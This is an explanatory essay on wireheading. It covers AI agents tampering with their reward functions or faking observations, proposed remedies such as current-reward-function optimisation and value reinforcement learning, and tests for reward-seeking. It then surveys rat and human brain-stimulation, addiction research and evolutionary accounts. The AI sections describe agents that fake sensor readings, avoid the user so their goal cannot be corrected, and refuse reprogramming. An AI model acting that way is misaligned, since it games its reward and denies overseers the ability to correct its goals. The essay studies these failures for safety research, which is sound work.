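An agent's actions can affect its reward along two causal paths, either through the rocks and diamonds, which is work, or through the weights, which is tampering. Without a path there can be no incentive, but a path does not guarantee one, because the actual influence along it may be zero.

The proposed solution is current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs. Let S be the state of the board at a future step. An ordinary agent expects to receive R(S; the weights at that step), while a current-reward-function agent scores the same state as R(S; the weights now). This removes the causal arrow from future weights to future reward, so the agent gains nothing directly by setting both weights to +1.

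A longer route remains, because the weights also guide what the agent does later:

- first action → later weights → later action → positions of rocks and diamonds → reward by the present weights

An agent that plans for this effect behaves like the realistic agent. It avoids both the user and the weights and keeps collecting rocks, protecting its faulty goal. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that ignores the effect and plans as if its present weights would guide all its future moves. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past, receives the correction and then collects diamonds.

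The agent that accepts correction has the same blind spot that exposed the ignorant agent of the 2016 paper to accidents, but here it lets the user change the agent's goal. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user update it. The agent that accepts correction has no reason to look for the user either, so its good result also depends on where the user stands.

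Both designs also need the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

Another design lets the agent plan for correction without resisting it. The agent treats the intended reward function as a fixed fact that it doesn't know, and the user's corrections as evidence about it. If it trusts the user, it seeks their corrections as early as possible. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user for this information, or ignore a correction it wrongly judges to be uninformative.

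### Tampering with what the reward function sees

An agent that leaves its reward function intact can still feed it false observations. In a second gridworld, the agent sees only the four squares nearest to it on one side, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. It can visit a special square to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. It earns the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then going to the goal area.

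Current-reward-function optimisation does not help when an agent fakes its observations, because the present reward function gives the faked observations full reward. The agent's action changes how its observations relate to the world, which raises the reward without changing the reward function.

The remedy has to give the reward function more information. The function could receive the full history of actions and observations and reward only one exact sequence of honest moves. This works in principle, but Everitt and colleagues note that a designer who knew the right moves could just program them. Hibbard's more practical option is to have the reward function score the agent's beliefs, so that the agent gains nothing from fakes it knows about.

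The reward function then must be able to read those beliefs. One model might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old format would encourage the opposite of the intended behaviour.

### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different remedy, in which the agent treats reward as evidence about what it should want. A person rewards the state of the world according to a true utility function, which the agent doesn't know. If the agent has altered its sensors, it may receive a different reward from the one the person issued. The agent tries to infer the true function from the rewards it receives and to bring about states that the function rates highly.

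This is not enough without a further constraint, because an agent can manufacture the evidence. Suppose a chess agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the person wants it to win and a 1/3 chance that they want it to lose. It can move to a neutral position, worth 0 in either case, or to a losing one, worth −1 if the person wants a win and +1 if they want a loss. By the agent's present beliefs, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. But if it also fixes its sensor to report +1, it will take the reading as proof that the person wanted it to lose, so it now expects a value of 1. Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent without such a constraint is equivalent to an ordinary reward maximiser.

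Their constraint compares two predictions about reward in a state s. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will receive reward r there. C(r | s) is the probability that r is what an honest report would be, given the agent's uncertainty about the true utility function. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to.

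Suppose there are three possible rewards and the agent doesn't know which positions win. An accurate sensor would report +1 with probability 1/3. If the agent has rigged the sensor to always report +1, it will receive +1 with certainty. These probabilities differ, so the constraint forbids rigging the sensor, without anyone having to give the agent a list of ways to tamper.

Everitt and Hutter proved that, for permitted actions, the reward drops out of the calculation and the agent maximises the value of the state by its present beliefs about the true utility function. The agent can still learn, which they compare to looking in a fridge for milk, where deciding to look should not change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing some should. In their toy simulation with 20 states and rewards from −3 to 3, the ordinary agent always chose a state with a faked reward of 3. Under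 most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states whose rewards were not faked.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work. The designer also has to supply starting beliefs about possible utility functions, and these beliefs must agree with the agent's predictions of reward wherever the sensors are accurate. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* warns that if a designer specifies only a starting utility function and rules for updating it on evidence, the system may develop in surprising ways, some of which resemble wireheading.

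### A goal that names the reading

Suppose the AI system whose task is to cool the planet is a present-goal agent, and its goal is for the thermometers to show low readings. It considers putting them in liquid nitrogen and finds that this would serve its present goal perfectly. It would even refuse to be reprogrammed to care about the planet's temperature, because that would lead to higher readings. Judging by present goals protects whatever goal the agent has, including a goal about a measurement.

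Everitt and Hutter formalize this case with a utility function equal to the reward the agent observes. An agent with this function maximizes its utility by fixing the reward at its top value, even though it judges by its present utility function. The function also fits every reward the agent could see, genuine or faked, so a value learner can't rule it out by observation. It can only start by giving the function a low probability.

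In the chess example of the 2016 self-modification paper, the agent's original utility is the reward it receives. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem implies that the agent won't rewrite its utility function, but doesn't rule out its altering the chess program to report wins. A reward maximiser can therefore be a realistic agent and protect its goal of high reward as carefully as Omohundro's machine protects its goal of winning.

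The refusal therefore depends mostly on what the goal refers to. Hibbard suggests describing the target in advance and letting the agent find it in the model it learns. For example, an agent that scores 1 when John Smith is healthy would have to recognise both John Smith and his health. If the description matches nothing in the model, the agent fails or keeps searching. Worse, the description could match the wrong thing, such as his medical record.

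### Mistaken forecasts

The realistic agent also has to predict what a change will do to it. Everitt and colleagues assume that it knows this and say that future work should relax the assumption.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi refuses a pill because he knows it would make him want to kill people. Yampolskiy thinks the argument fails here, because in real life someone who finds a pill doesn't know what it does. He argues that even an agent that judges the effects of changing its reward function with 99% accuracy will get one such decision in a hundred wrong. Since a superintelligent machine will make trillions of decisions per second, it will go astray as soon as it is turned on.

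If each decision carries an independent 1% risk of error, the chance of avoiding any error over n decisions is 0.99ⁿ, which is about half after 69 decisions and about 1 in 23,000 after a thousand. The arithmetic is correct, but applying it to all of a machine's decisions assumes that nearly all of them are about changing itself. A chess machine that considers a trillion positions has not made a trillion decisions about its own goals. The risk depends on how many changes the agent actually makes, and an agent that isn't sure what a change would do can usually decline it, as Gandhi can refuse a strange pill. Wrongly refusing a good change makes the agent somewhat less efficient but leaves its goals intact.

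The errors are also unlikely to be independent. If an agent reasons soundly about one kind of change, it can make that kind of change a thousand times without error. In the extreme case, where one shared assumption decides every forecast, the chance of avoiding error stays at 99% however many changes the agent makes. But shared errors also make it less useful to check each change several times. Three independent checks that each miss 1% of faults would together miss one in a million, but if all three rely on the same false assumption, they would miss as many as one check does.

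A weaker version of the objection still holds. If an agent makes a million changes to itself and wants at least a 99% chance of keeping its goals throughout, it needs an error rate of no more than about one in 100 million per change, assuming errors are independent. It also can't learn from this kind of mistake in the usual way, because once a change has altered its goals, the agent judges by the new ones, sees nothing to repair, and will defend them.

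Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, agrees that his agents need an accurate model of the world, but argues that agents without one will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. This argument holds for gross errors, but a system could predict the behavior of ordinary objects very well, because it gets constant feedback on them, and still be poor at predicting the effects of a rare change to its own program.

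Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understands its own design might decide that its real purpose is to fulfil goals in general, and switch to easier ones. That describes the hedonistic agent, but a realistic agent would not adopt this more general goal just because it understood its design, since it would judge the switch by the goal it already has.

### Does training by reward produce an agent that wants reward?

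The arguments so far assume that someone has specified the agent's goal. Most modern systems get their goals from training, so a system trained by reward could be either a reward maximiser or a present-goal agent that cares about something else. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that such training does not by default produce an agent that wants reward.

The mechanics of training support part of his case. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the program adjusts the agent's internal settings θ after each action by

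change in θ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here R is the reward and α sets the size of the adjustment. The last term is the direction that makes the agent more likely to take the same action a in the same situation s. The reward only scales the adjustment, so the agent need not observe, predict or have any concept of the reward. Turner concludes that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, so training builds habits and values from what the agent was doing when the reward came.

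Suppose the cleaning robot never covers its sensor during training. Its rewards come after it notices dirt and moves towards it, so training strengthens those steps. Later it becomes clever enough to see that covering the sensor with a cloth would bring full reward. If the values it already has are about dirt and floors, it refuses for the same reason as the chess machine. It may also avoid the cloth because it foresees that the reward would train it to care about cloths.

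Turner's view allows that trained agents may still tamper. If the robot accidentally drops a cloth on its sensor during training, the high reward strengthens that behaviour too, much as Eurisko's scoring system promoted rule H59. On this view, whether an agent tampers depends on what it happened to try, and cleverness alone isn't enough.

Capable planners may still come to care about reward, because training favours whatever scores highest. Suppose a grader marks 5% of good work as bad, in a predictable way. An agent that aims at good work gets full marks 95% of the time, while an agent that aims at the grader's approval could get them every time. Training then favours the second agent, if its behaviour appears at all. A capable agent will probably also have a model of the grader, since the grader's habits help to predict what will succeed. A goal of pleasing the grader also carries over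 across tasks. But if the grader makes no errors, both agents get the same marks, and reward alone cannot select between them.

An agent might also care about both work and reward. Suppose it values each unit of work at 1 and each point of reward at w. In the ten-step example, honest work is then worth 10 + 10w and tampering 80w, so the agent tampers if w is more than 1/7. If tampering yielded 8,000 points instead of 80, the agent would tamper if w were more than about 1/800. Even if reward is not a trained agent's main goal, a slight interest in it could lead the agent to tamper when tampering yields enough reward, unless that interest levels off as the reward grows.

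Either kind of agent could have a record of honest work, so a useful test would give the agent a chance to tamper that it clearly understands but has never encountered in training. A reward maximiser should take the first chance that would increase its reward, whereas an agent with Turner's kind of values should decline until something has reinforced tampering.

Experimenters could also tell the agent, truthfully and credibly, that it will get no reward for the next run. A reward maximiser should stop working at once, while an agent that values the work should carry on, and any habits should fade only with further training. Experimenters could estimate w by varying how much reward the agent gains by tampering.

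All of these tests need a comparison in which the agent believes nobody will detect or punish tampering, because a reward maximiser would also refuse to tamper if it expected to lose reward by doing so. If an agent tampers only after training has rewarded tampering, its behaviour fits either account.

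## What rats, patients and addicts do when reward can be had directly

Electrodes and addictive drugs act on the brain's reward system without the food, sex or company that normally activates it. Researchers have used both since the 1950s to give animals, and a few people, direct access to reward. Nobody knows exactly which brain activity corresponds to a machine's reward signal, but these experiments show how often direct access takes over behaviour and what can compete with it.

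### Olds and Milner's rats

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered self-stimulation by accident at McGill University in 1953. According to Olds's own account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, they were aiming at a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, but one rat's electrode missed. The experimenter gave that rat a mild current through the electrode whenever it went to one corner of a large box, and the rat kept going back there. By giving it a pulse for each step in the right direction, they could then lead it to almost any spot in the box. They never definitively verified where the electrode was, but according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022), an X-ray suggested that its tip lay in or near the septal area, just above the hypothalamus.

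Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, then let 15 rats stimulate themselves. Pressing a lever sent current through the electrode and brought no other reward. Each day the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour, as a control. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the scoring, in which the experimenters divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those with at least one press. These are some of the results, from SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes:

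| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a response, current on | Current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Medial geniculate body | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The four septal rats clearly pressed for the current. The last two rats pressed only when the lever delivered no current, so stimulation at their sites was probably unpleasant. The scores measure persistence more than speed, because a rat that pressed once every half minute would score 100%. Most sites were also tested in only one or two rats.

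*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains. Without any current, a rat pressed about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal was in front of the only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding current, it pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. Rates were about 200 an hour with the electrode at the front of the forebrain, often about 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus, and up to 7,000 in part of the midbrain. In an early survey of 76 electrodes, 36 produced approach, 11 produced avoidance, and 29 had no effect on motivation.

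To test whether the rats pressed compulsively because they were confined in a small box, Olds had hungry rats run a maze, some for food and some for a pulse of current at the end. By the end of the test, the rats running for current were as fast as those running for food. Their first run took more than 100 seconds on the first day but only 12 on the fourth, before they had received any current that day, so they had learned where the reward was and went to get it. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave increasingly painful shocks to their feet. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured to reach food.

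The electrode seems to have activated the systems that handle ordinary rewards, since the value of direct stimulation could still depend on the state of the body. At some sites, rats pressed more when they were hungry. One castrated rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus responded to a weak current after being injected with testosterone, but ignored a current more than three times as strong when its hormone level was low.

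### Whether rats press until they die

The original studies support the claim that a rat with such a lever will press it to exhaustion for some electrode sites, but to starvation only under particular conditions. Popular accounts say the rat will press until it dies. *Reinforcement or Reward in Learning*, a reference entry, gives the slightly more cautious description "to the point of starvation or exhaustion".

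Olds let rats press continuously for up to 48 hours. One, with an electrode in the hypothalamus, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Rats with forebrain electrodes behaved differently. One pressed 1,000 times an hour in daily one-hour sessions, but only 1,000 times in a whole day when it had unlimited access. Satiation, the weakening of a reward as an animal gets more of it, therefore protected only some rats, depending on where the electrode was. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a University of Michigan review from the 1960s, reports the same difference. The highest rate it gives, about 10,000 presses an hour, came from electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, where rats stopped only when physically exhausted.

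Hungry rats could ignore food in favor of brain stimulation. In another test that Olds describes, a rat that had not eaten for 24 hours entered a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms. It received brain stimulation halfway down one arm, always stopped there, and never reached the food. But missing a meal in one test doesn't show that a rat would starve itself to death.

The best-known evidence that rats will starve themselves for brain stimulation comes from Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*. Their rats could get food for only about an hour a day, and the lever for brain stimulation was available in that same hour, so pressing it took time away from their only meal. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent the hour stimulating themselves and ate too little to survive, while rats with septal electrodes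 still ate. When Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous Opportunity for Reinforcing Brain Stimulation*, gave rats access to stimulation around the clock, they kept pressing for weeks but also ate and slept.

The claim is closer to the truth for cocaine. In *Toxicity Associated with Long-Term Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine Self-Administration in the Rat*, Bozarth and Wise (1985) gave rats unlimited access to either cocaine or heroin for 30 days. About 90% of the cocaine group died, compared with 36% of the heroin group. But the rats lived alone, and cocaine suppresses appetite and is poisonous in large amounts, so these deaths don't show what reward by itself would do.

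### Patients with electrodes

In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in the brains of patients at Tulane University. His paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two men who each carried a portable stimulator with three buttons, each connected to a different part of the brain. One man, who had narcolepsy, mostly pressed the button for the septal area. He said it felt as though he were building up to an orgasm, and that he pressed so often partly because he could not reach one. The other man, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that stimulated part of the thalamus, even though other buttons felt better. It gave him the feeling of almost recalling a memory, which frustrated him.

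Heath's best-known patient was B-19, a young man whom Moan and Heath described in 1972 in *Septal Stimulation for the Initiation of Heterosexual Behavior in a Homosexual Male*. He reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, pressed the button many hundreds of times in a session, and protested when the researchers took the device away. They were using the stimulation to try to change his sexual orientation. That is ethically indefensible, and it makes his reports hard to interpret because he knew what they hoped to see.

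Another observation by Heath's group shows that the number of presses can be misleading. One subject pressed a lever steadily for stimulation, and when the experimenters secretly switched off the current, he continued at the same rate for as many as 2,000 presses until they told him to stop. He had gone seven hours without food and kept glancing at a tray of it, but did not eat until the session ended. Olds's first rat with a lever, by contrast, pressed about seven times after the current went off and then fell asleep. The man may have pressed simply because he thought the experimenters wanted him to.

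*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the clearest human case. A middle-aged woman had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain and could control the stimulator at home. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At her worst, she used it all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the current, and she tampered with the device to make the stimulation stronger. She sometimes asked her family to limit her use, but soon demanded the device back. Attacks of anxiety and long periods of inactivity accompanied her compulsive use.

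This case is very close to wireheading as an AI researcher would describe it, including the interference with the hardware. It shows that a person can become trapped in this way, but not how often this would happen, because doctors are far more likely to publish a remarkable case than one where a patient uses a stimulator as instructed. The woman also had severe pain, which gave her another reason to keep the current on.

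People's reports also varied with the electrode's location. The Michigan review mentions "extreme euphoria" from electrodes believed to be in the pathway where rats press fastest, and milder well-being or pain relief from electrodes elsewhere. Some patients with frontal electrodes said they wanted to marry the investigator, which suggests that the current could do more than produce pleasure.

### Wanting and liking

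Heath's patient with epilepsy pressed most often for a feeling that frustrated him. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson offer an explanation in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016). They use "liking" for the pleasure a reward gives when it arrives, and "wanting" for the pull that a reward or a cue for it has on attention and behaviour. The two usually occur together, but they depend on partly separate brain systems. Dopamine, a chemical some brain cells use to signal to others, is central to wanting and much less important for liking.

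Much of the evidence comes from rats' facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, so researchers can measure a rat's response to a taste without making the rat work for it. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the brain regions most relevant here. These rats would starve beside food unless someone fed them, but they still licked their lips normally when they tasted sugar.

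Berridge and Valenstein (1991), in *What psychological process mediates feeding evoked by electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus?*, tested whether stimulation that made rats eat eagerly did so by making food taste better. If it did, the rats should have licked their lips more at sugar while the current was on. They did not, and some showed more signs of dislike. Olds had found that the sites where stimulation increased eating usually also produced very high rates of self-stimulation, so the fastest lever pressing may come from sites that produce a lot of wanting and little liking.

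These facial reactions measure the response to a taste, and nobody can directly observe whether a rat enjoys the current. But the distinction between wanting and liking means that 5,000 presses an hour are not evidence of enormous pleasure. It also weakens the idea that wireheading would at least make the wirehead happy. Someone could press the button compulsively and enjoy it very little, as Portenoy's patient may have done. In Berridge and Robinson's theory, repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive, so a user craves the drug more but enjoys it no more than before, or even less.

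### Redish's model of addiction

The neuroscientist David Redish proposed a mathematical account of how a drug could come to dominate choice in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). It starts from an ordinary model of learning. An animal has a value V for a cue or an action, which is the reward it expects to follow. When the reward R arrives, it compares the two:

δ = R − V

Here δ is the prediction error, which is positive if the reward was better than expected and negative if it was worse. The animal then corrects its expectation by a fraction α of the error:

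new V = V + αδ

This simplified version covers a single cue and a single reward. The full model also includes rewards expected later, discounted for delay. Recordings from animals show that many dopamine cells behave roughly like δ. They fire strongly at an unexpected reward and hardly change their firing when a reward arrives exactly as predicted. So once an animal has learned what to expect, the error is close to zero and V stops changing.

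Drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expected the dose. Redish represented this by a drug term D and changed the error to

δ = max(R − V + D, D).

The maximum keeps the error at D or above after every dose, however high V already is, so learning can't cancel the drug's false signal that things went better than expected. If the rule were only R − V + D, V would rise to R + D and stop there, and the drug would act like a somewhat larger natural reward.

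Suppose food and a drug each give a reward of 1, the drug adds D = 0.2, the learning rate α is 0.5, and both values start at zero. After the first dose, the drug's error is 1.2 and its value becomes 0.6. After the second, the error is 1 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the value becomes 0.9. At the fourth dose, the ordinary calculation would give an error of 0.15, so the minimum of 0.2 applies, and the value rises by 0.1 with this and every later dose.

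| Times received | Value of food | Value of drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.75 |

If the animal has an alternative it values at 5, the drug's value exceeds that at the 43rd dose. As long as the animal keeps taking the drug, the drug's value will eventually exceed that of any alternative whose value is fixed. In the terms used for machines, the drug corrupts the agent's training signal, which can happen without the agent planning or understanding anything.

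The model explains why use can escalate and why users become less sensitive to its drawbacks, but several of its predictions have failed. One concerns blocking, in which an animal that already expects a reward after one cue learns little about a second cue presented alongside the first, because the reward no longer produces a prediction error. In the model, cocaine always produces an error, so blocking should not occur. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, found that it did.

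Redish's rule also implies that a drug's value can't fall after a disappointing dose. In *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected* (2010), Marks, Kearns and colleagues trained rats on two levers that each gave a large dose, then substantially reduced the dose on one. Under the rule, that lever's value should keep rising, though perhaps more slowly. But when the rats could choose between the levers, they had shifted away from it, which suggests that they had lowered their expectations in the ordinary way. In *A unified framework for addiction* (2008), Redish and colleagues proposed that addiction can arise from ten vulnerabilities in decision-making, of which the uncancelled error is only one.

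Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) applied the model to artificial agents in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They used the video game Snake, in which a snake grows by eating seeds, and added a "drug" seed alongside the healthy one. They worked out conditions under which a simple learning program would become addicted, and produced such behaviour in simulations. The result shows that the mechanism can occur in a program, but because the researchers supplied the drug, it shows little about whether ordinary training would create such a flaw. The animal evidence against an error that never cancels also gives no reason to expect the same pattern in every agent that can reach its reward.

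### When there is something else to choose

Most early experiments gave an animal a drug or an electrode and very little else to do. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between a lever that gave intravenous cocaine and one that gave a drink sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Ninety-four percent of the rats preferred saccharin. The preference did not reverse at larger doses of cocaine, or in rats that had greatly increased their cocaine intake over earlier long daily sessions.

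*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues, 2010) later pooled several years of such experiments from the same laboratory. It found that even among the rats with the heaviest past use, fewer than 15% continued to choose cocaine. This is a problem for Redish's model, in which the drug's value grows with use. Too little use can't explain the result, because these rats had taken a great deal of cocaine before they were offered the choice.

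Rats taste a sweet drink at once, while intravenous cocaine takes several seconds to affect the brain. In a later study from the same group, *Pharmacokinetics trumps pharmacodynamics during cocaine choice* (2021), Canchy, Girardeau and colleagues delayed the sweet drink and found that the rats' preference shifted towards cocaine. Rats may choose saccharin largely because it arrives sooner, rather than because they value it more. An electrode acts almost immediately, so rats might not choose an alternative over direct stimulation even if they choose it over cocaine.

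Social contact can also compete with drugs. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, Venniro, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained rats to press one lever for methamphetamine and another to briefly open a door to a second rat. When they had to choose, the rats almost always chose the other rat. Even rats that had met the researchers' criteria for addiction-like behaviour did so, and a similar preference appeared with heroin. The rats took more of the drug again when the experimenters delayed the social contact or punished them for choosing it.

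### When pressing brings punishment

Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and their colleagues at the University of Geneva came closer to pure wireheading. They modified dopamine cells in mice so that light would activate them, and let the mice press a lever to switch on a laser. This method was more precise than Olds's electrodes, which stimulated every kind of cell near the tip. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (2015), they showed that the mice worked hard for this stimulation alone. When the researchers added foot shocks, some mice stopped pressing the lever and others continued.

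*Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (2018) reported that about 60% of the mice kept pressing despite the shocks and about 40% stopped. The persistent mice had stronger connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in weighing up outcomes, to the dorsal striatum, which helps to control actions. When the researchers strengthened these connections in mice that had stopped, those mice became compulsive, and weakening them in persistent mice had the opposite effect. The stronger connections are therefore unlikely to be merely a result of more pressing. The mice were genetically very similar and had the same training, so differences in genes or opportunity don't easily explain why only some became compulsive.

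Compulsion is less common with cocaine. In *Synaptic mechanism underlying serotonin modulation of transition to cocaine addiction*, Li, Simmler and colleagues (2021), also from Lüscher's laboratory, found that only about 20% of ordinary mice kept taking cocaine despite punishment. Cocaine also raises serotonin, another signalling chemical. In mice whose serotonin system did not respond to the drug, the share that persisted was close to that for direct dopamine stimulation. In *Evidence for Addiction-like Behavior in the Rat*, Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza (2004) reached a similar figure by a different method. After about three months of access to cocaine, 17% of their rats met all three criteria: persistence under punishment, difficulty in stopping when the drug was unavailable, and willingness to work very hard for it.

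More animals seem to become compulsive when their access to dopamine is more direct, although most of the evidence for this comparison comes from one laboratory. Even with direct access, a large minority of mice stopped pressing the lever when pressing became painful. The mice had no attractive alternative to the lever, so fewer than 60% might persist in a richer environment.

### How many drug users become dependent

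Most people who try alcohol, cocaine or cannabis never become dependent on it, but most people who try nicotine do. The best estimates of lifetime risk are fairly old. Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues (2011), in *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence*, used a large survey of American adults to estimate the chance that someone who tries a substance will ever become dependent:

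| Substance | Estimated lifetime chance of dependence after first use |
|---|---|
| Nicotine | 68% |
| Alcohol | 23% |
| Cocaine | 21% |
| Cannabis | 9% |

More recent figures for illicit drugs are similar. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in its *World Drug Report 2024* that 292 million people used an illicit drug in 2022 and that 64 million, or about 22% of them, had a drug use disorder. This share of current users probably overstates the chance that a new user will develop a disorder, because people who tried a drug once and stopped years ago aren't counted, while people with a disorder keep using and are counted every year.

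Nicotine has by far the highest rate of dependence in the table, but few smokers would call a cigarette the greatest pleasure of their lives. Tobacco is cheap and legal, a smoker can have dozens of small doses a day, and each cigarette does little immediate harm. Dependence rates therefore reflect how easily and how often people can get a reward, as well as how strong it is. Existing drugs have side effects, cost money and wear off, while a device that stimulated reward directly might have none of these drawbacks. About four in five people who try cocaine avoid dependence, but this is weak evidence that the same share would resist such a device.

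## Why evolution left humans only partly protected

Natural selection can shape a species' responses only to conditions its ancestors met. If a plant gave many of them a false reward, and those who liked it left fewer descendants, the species could evolve a distaste for that plant, but it would not gain a general ability to recognise false rewards. No human ancestor encountered an electrode, so selection never acted on how people respond to one.

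The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) expects that if animals encounter a drug often enough, selection will eventually favour those that don't find it very rewarding. A simple calculation shows how much this selection depends on how often they encounter the drug.

### How rare exposure slows selection

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a drug reduces the number of descendants a user leaves by 20%, and a new gene variant protects its carriers from the drug without any drawbacks. If 1 person in 1,000 ever encounters the drug, the variant's average advantage, which geneticists call the selection coefficient (s), is 0.2/1,000 = 0.0002. If 1 person in 10 encounters it, s is 0.02.

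In a population of N breeding adults, each with two copies of the gene, a single new copy of the variant takes roughly

t = 2 ln(2N)/s generations

to replace all the others, where ln is the natural logarithm. With N = 10,000 and 25 years to a generation, the results are as follows.

| | Drug met in 1 of 1,000 lives | Drug met in 1 of 10 lives |
|---|---|---|
| Selection coefficient s | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
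| Time to replace all other copies | about 99,000 generations (2.5 million years) | about 990 generations (25,000 years) |
| Chance that one new copy ever does so | about 1 in 2,500 | about 1 in 25 |

The formula assumes that exposure, harm and population size stay constant. It also assumes an additive effect, meaning that a second copy of the variant helps as much as the first. If one copy gave full protection, the last stage would take much longer.

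The formula also leaves out genetic drift, the random change in a variant's frequency that occurs when some carriers happen to have more children than others. A new variant starts with one carrier, who may have no children or may not pass it on. The chance that an additive variant spreads to the whole population is about 2s, which gives the last row of the table. A variant with no effect would have a chance of 1 in 20,000, so at the lower exposure the protective variant is only eight times as likely to spread this way.

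Drift also makes the figure of 99,000 generations unreliable. Even a neutral variant that happens to take over does so in about 4N generations on average, or 40,000 here, so a copy of the protective variant that took over would spread faster than the formula predicts. The larger obstacle is that so few copies take over at all. If a suitable mutation appeared once every 100 generations, the population would wait about 250,000 generations for a successful one at the lower exposure, and about 2,500 at the higher.

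Any harmful side effect further weakens selection for the variant. Suppose the variant also slightly dulls the pleasure of ordinary food, which reduces its carriers' number of descendants by 0.1%. At the higher exposure, the variant still has a net advantage of 1.9%. At the lower exposure, the loss is five times the benefit, so selection removes the variant.

A general defence against false reward would probably have such side effects. An animal can't sense its own fitness, so it can only check a reward against other signals from its body. *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution* (Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein, 2008) describes a classic finding that rats avoid a new food after a single bad experience, but only if it involves nausea. This protects rats against many poisons, but it wouldn't protect them against an electrode that gives pleasure without causing nausea.

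The harm from false alarms also makes a detector of false reward less likely to evolve. In *An evolutionary perspective on substance abuse*, the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse explains why people can routinely block pain, cough and anxiety with medicines and come to little harm. These defences do little damage compared with the dangers they guard against, so selection has set them to go off even when they aren't needed. A detector of false reward that went off too easily would make an animal refuse good food and willing mates, reducing its chances of surviving and reproducing.

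This calculation explains the lack of a defence against any one rare drug better than it explains the lack of a general defence. A hundred different false rewards, each as rare as the drug in the first example, would together give a general defence an advantage of 0.02, enough for it to spread if it reduced fitness only slightly in other ways. The size of that reduction therefore matters at least as much as the rarity of the drugs in explaining why humans lack a general defence.

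### Whether our ancestors met drugs

Evolutionary biologists disagree about how new drugs are to humans. The usual view is that addiction is an evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait shaped by past conditions works badly in new ones. Nesse and Berridge (1997), in *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective*, argue that pure drugs and direct ways of taking them, such as injection, are new in human history. A drug that produces good feelings falsely signals a fitness benefit, and a user may keep wanting it after it stops giving pleasure.

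Critics of this kind of explanation point out that sex and chocolate also act on dopamine. Nesse replies in Cowles Business Media's *Why Drugs Please Humans* (1998) that the brain dampens its response to natural rewards, and that drugs bypass this by acting directly on the brain. He accepts that people have long used drugs, but says they did so without today's purity, supply and methods of delivery. Mundell's Reuters report *The Evolutionary Roots of Addiction* (1997) quotes Nesse and Berridge's conclusion that the drug problem is "rooted in the fundamental design of the human nervous system".

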